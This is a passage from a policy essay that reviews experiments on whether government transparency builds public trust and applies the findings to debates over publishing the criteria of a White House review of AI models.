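Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency in trust in government*, ran three experiments in each of two countries, with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. The Dutch students read web pages about their local government's policy on air pollution, and the Koreans read about their national government's policy on identity theft. In one experiment, the pages fully explained how officials had reached a decision. In another, they gave a balanced description of the policy, including its weaknesses, and in the third they reported good or bad results. Control groups read nothing. All the students then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale.

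| Average rating for competence | Dutch control group | Dutch readers | Korean control group | Korean readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of the decision | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| Balanced account of the policy | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97 |
| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87 |

The Korean ratings fell in three comparisons, by 0.93, 0.40 and 1.06 points, which are large drops on such a short scale. None of the Dutch groups differed significantly from its control group. Dutch students who read good news rated the government slightly higher than those who read bad news, but the overall test for that experiment gave a p-value of 0.158, so chance could easily explain the difference.

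Ratings for honesty did not change significantly in either country. This does not support the expectation that openness makes a government look more honest, and it suggests that readers were reacting mainly to what they learned about the government's performance.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suspected that Koreans, who live in a more hierarchical culture, were more disturbed to find that their government was fallible. They also offered a simpler explanation, that the Dutch were more used to open government and critical news coverage. Either might be right, but the experiments can't separate the effect of national culture from that of the subject, because the two groups read about different problems and different levels of government. The researchers chose the subjects so that people in each country would care about them. Each Korean comparison included only 46 to 55 students at leading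 universities, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain.

### When regulators publish their decisions

A larger Dutch experiment is closer to the AI case because it concerned regulators. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed 1,546 adults who roughly matched the Dutch population in age, sex and education. A control group read only a general description of an agency that supervised financial markets, schools or health care. Everyone else also read that the agency had found an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and later punished it. Some of them were also told the reasons for the punishment, some the procedure, some both and some neither.

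Publishing the decisions raised trust slightly. The version people read accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust (partial eta squared of 0.020). The effect was clear for the education and health inspectorates but not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Giving reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of openness only for the education inspectorate, which participants also thought had the most difficult decision.

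People who learned only the decisions gained about as much trust overall as those who got a fuller account. For an AI review, this suggests that publishing outcomes, such as the number of models officials had restricted, might produce most of the public confidence that publication can bring. The finding is weaker evidence for publishing procedures, although there are other reasons to publish them, such as letting companies plan.

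The content of the story may also have mattered more than the openness. Readers learned that the agency had caught and eventually punished an offender, and most of them approved. Their trust might have fallen if they had learned that the agency had overlooked the offence. An experiment in Argentina, *Transparency and Trust in Government* (2019), supports this. People who learned that the government was doing better than it had promised increased their trust in it more than people who received negative information.

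### Small average effects

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that openness raised trust on average, with an effect size of 0.13, which is small by the usual standards. The effect was weaker for information about how officials make decisions, which is much of what critics want the White House to release. The average may be too high if many of the estimates are observational. Ripamonti (2023), in *Government Transparency and Trust*, suggested that observational studies may exaggerate the link and that experiments give more ambiguous results. Well-run governments may be both more open and more trusted, even if openness doesn't produce trust.

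Knowing about a right to information doesn't seem to reassure Americans either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told American adults about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Their trust in federal agencies stayed the same or fell slightly. The White House's poll ratings on AI might therefore not change if it published the framework.

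In his doctoral thesis, *Transparency and trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen called transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that openness may not raise trust in a government but too little of it may lower it. In his experiments, trust could fall when people were disappointed by how open the government was. This fits the critics' position better than the claim that publication builds trust. It also suggests that token releases can reduce trust, as the 132 mostly blacked-out pages from the White House science office may have done.

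People may also judge openness without looking at what a government has published. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, found that those who believed a decision was transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as statements from outsiders, and actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. Few Americans would read a seven-page framework, but many may see a headline saying that the White House is hiding it, so on this evidence the headline could damage trust more than withholding the text does. An administration could also gain trust by persuading respected outsiders to call a secret process open, so public confidence is not proof that a review works.

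### What a poll on AI regulation can show

People can want oversight and trust a regulator while knowing almost nothing about what it does. The researchers asked participants about all three agencies before the Dutch experiment on regulators began.

| Share of respondents (%) | Financial regulator | Education inspectorate | Health inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider oversight in this field important | 81.2 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
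| Trust the agency to do its job well | 62.8 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Know reasonably well what the agency does | 27.8 | 58.9 | 54.0 |

At least 35 per cent of respondents trusted the financial regulator without having a reasonable idea of what it did. Such trust can be reasonable because people rely on courts, newspapers and politicians to notice when a regulator is failing. But those watchdogs need information to do this, even if most citizens never ask for it.

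A poll showing that Americans want binding rules for AI companies would not show that they want the criteria published. A secret licensing system would be binding, and some supporters of regulation might prefer one if they worried mainly about terrorists or foreign governments. Other people want publication without new rules, as some of the free-market groups that signed the coalition letter did.

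When asked whether they trust the government to test AI, many people will answer according to what they think of the president. De Fine Licht and Naurin pointed out that people who already dislike an official tend to interpret new information as confirming their opinion, so publication might do little to change these answers.

A more useful survey would describe the same review to all respondents and randomly vary whether the government publishes its rules. It would also ask separately about the threshold, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, the results and the test items. The wording would matter a great deal, because people tend to oppose "secret government rules" but support rules kept "confidential to protect national security."

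### Trust and deserved trust

Londoño treats public trust as the aim of testing. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should instead be well-placed trust, meaning that people trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* similarly points out that checks and balances rest on distrust of government, and distrusting a government is sometimes the healthiest choice.

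Suppose officials review ten models, six of them thoroughly and four carelessly. The public knows these proportions but cannot tell which reviews were careless, so a sensible person is 60 per cent confident in each. If officials then publish enough to show which were which, confidence rises to 100 per cent in the six thorough reviews and falls to zero in the four careless ones. The average is still 60 per cent, so a survey of average trust would detect no effect from publication.

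Without publication, a hospital that uses any model whose review is more likely than not to be sound would rely on all ten reviews and be wrong about four. Publication would let it rely on only the six sound ones.

If the public had started out 90 per cent confident in every review, publication would have cut average trust by 30 points and left the public better informed. A small or negative average effect is therefore poor evidence against publishing. The experiments usually measured how much people trusted an institution, not whether their trust was accurate. De Fine Licht and Naurin acknowledged that a loss of legitimacy can be highly valuable when openness reveals corruption or other misconduct. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a milder example, since it gave readers good reason to be less confident in the company's monitoring.

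Publishing a review can also reduce trust in it, even when that trust is deserved. De Fine Licht and Naurin described a British proposal to put cameras in operating theatres. Surgeons often work in a relaxed atmosphere with loud rock music playing, and they feared that seeing this would alarm patients. The music may help a surgeon concentrate for eight hours, but an outsider could mistake it for carelessness. Reports on AI tests are easy to misread in a similar way. A report of 50 ways around a model's safeguards sounds less reassuring than a report of none, even though it may reflect a more thorough examination.

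This kind of mistake can do harm because people who stop believing a competent review may ignore its warnings as well as its approvals. Publishing reasons along with the results would help, as would comments from independent experts who can say whether 50 flaws is a lot. Openness may also frustrate people who can't act on what they learn. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which people who had a say but little influence reacted worse than people who had no say. A software company that could read the criteria for trusted partners but couldn't appeal a rejection might be angrier than it is now.

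Officials who know the public is watching may also make the real decisions in private. When the European Union began televising Council of Ministers meetings, ministers held longer private lunches beforehand. Sweden's strong freedom-of-information rules have encouraged officials to talk instead of writing things down. If the White House published a procedure for AI reviews, officials and companies could still settle the important points by telephone, and the public might trust the process more than it deserved.

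De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish between information that officials release themselves and information from others, such as journalists and whistleblowers, which officials have less chance to tidy up. Naurin's earlier research with Catharina Lindstedt found that a free press was more effective against corruption than disclosure controlled by the government. *25 Years of Transparency Research*, a review of the wider evidence, also concluded that openness is better at reducing corruption and improving financial management than at winning trust. For AI reviews, an outside evaluator with the right to publish criticism is therefore a useful addition to the government's own disclosures, even if the criticism makes the public more worried.
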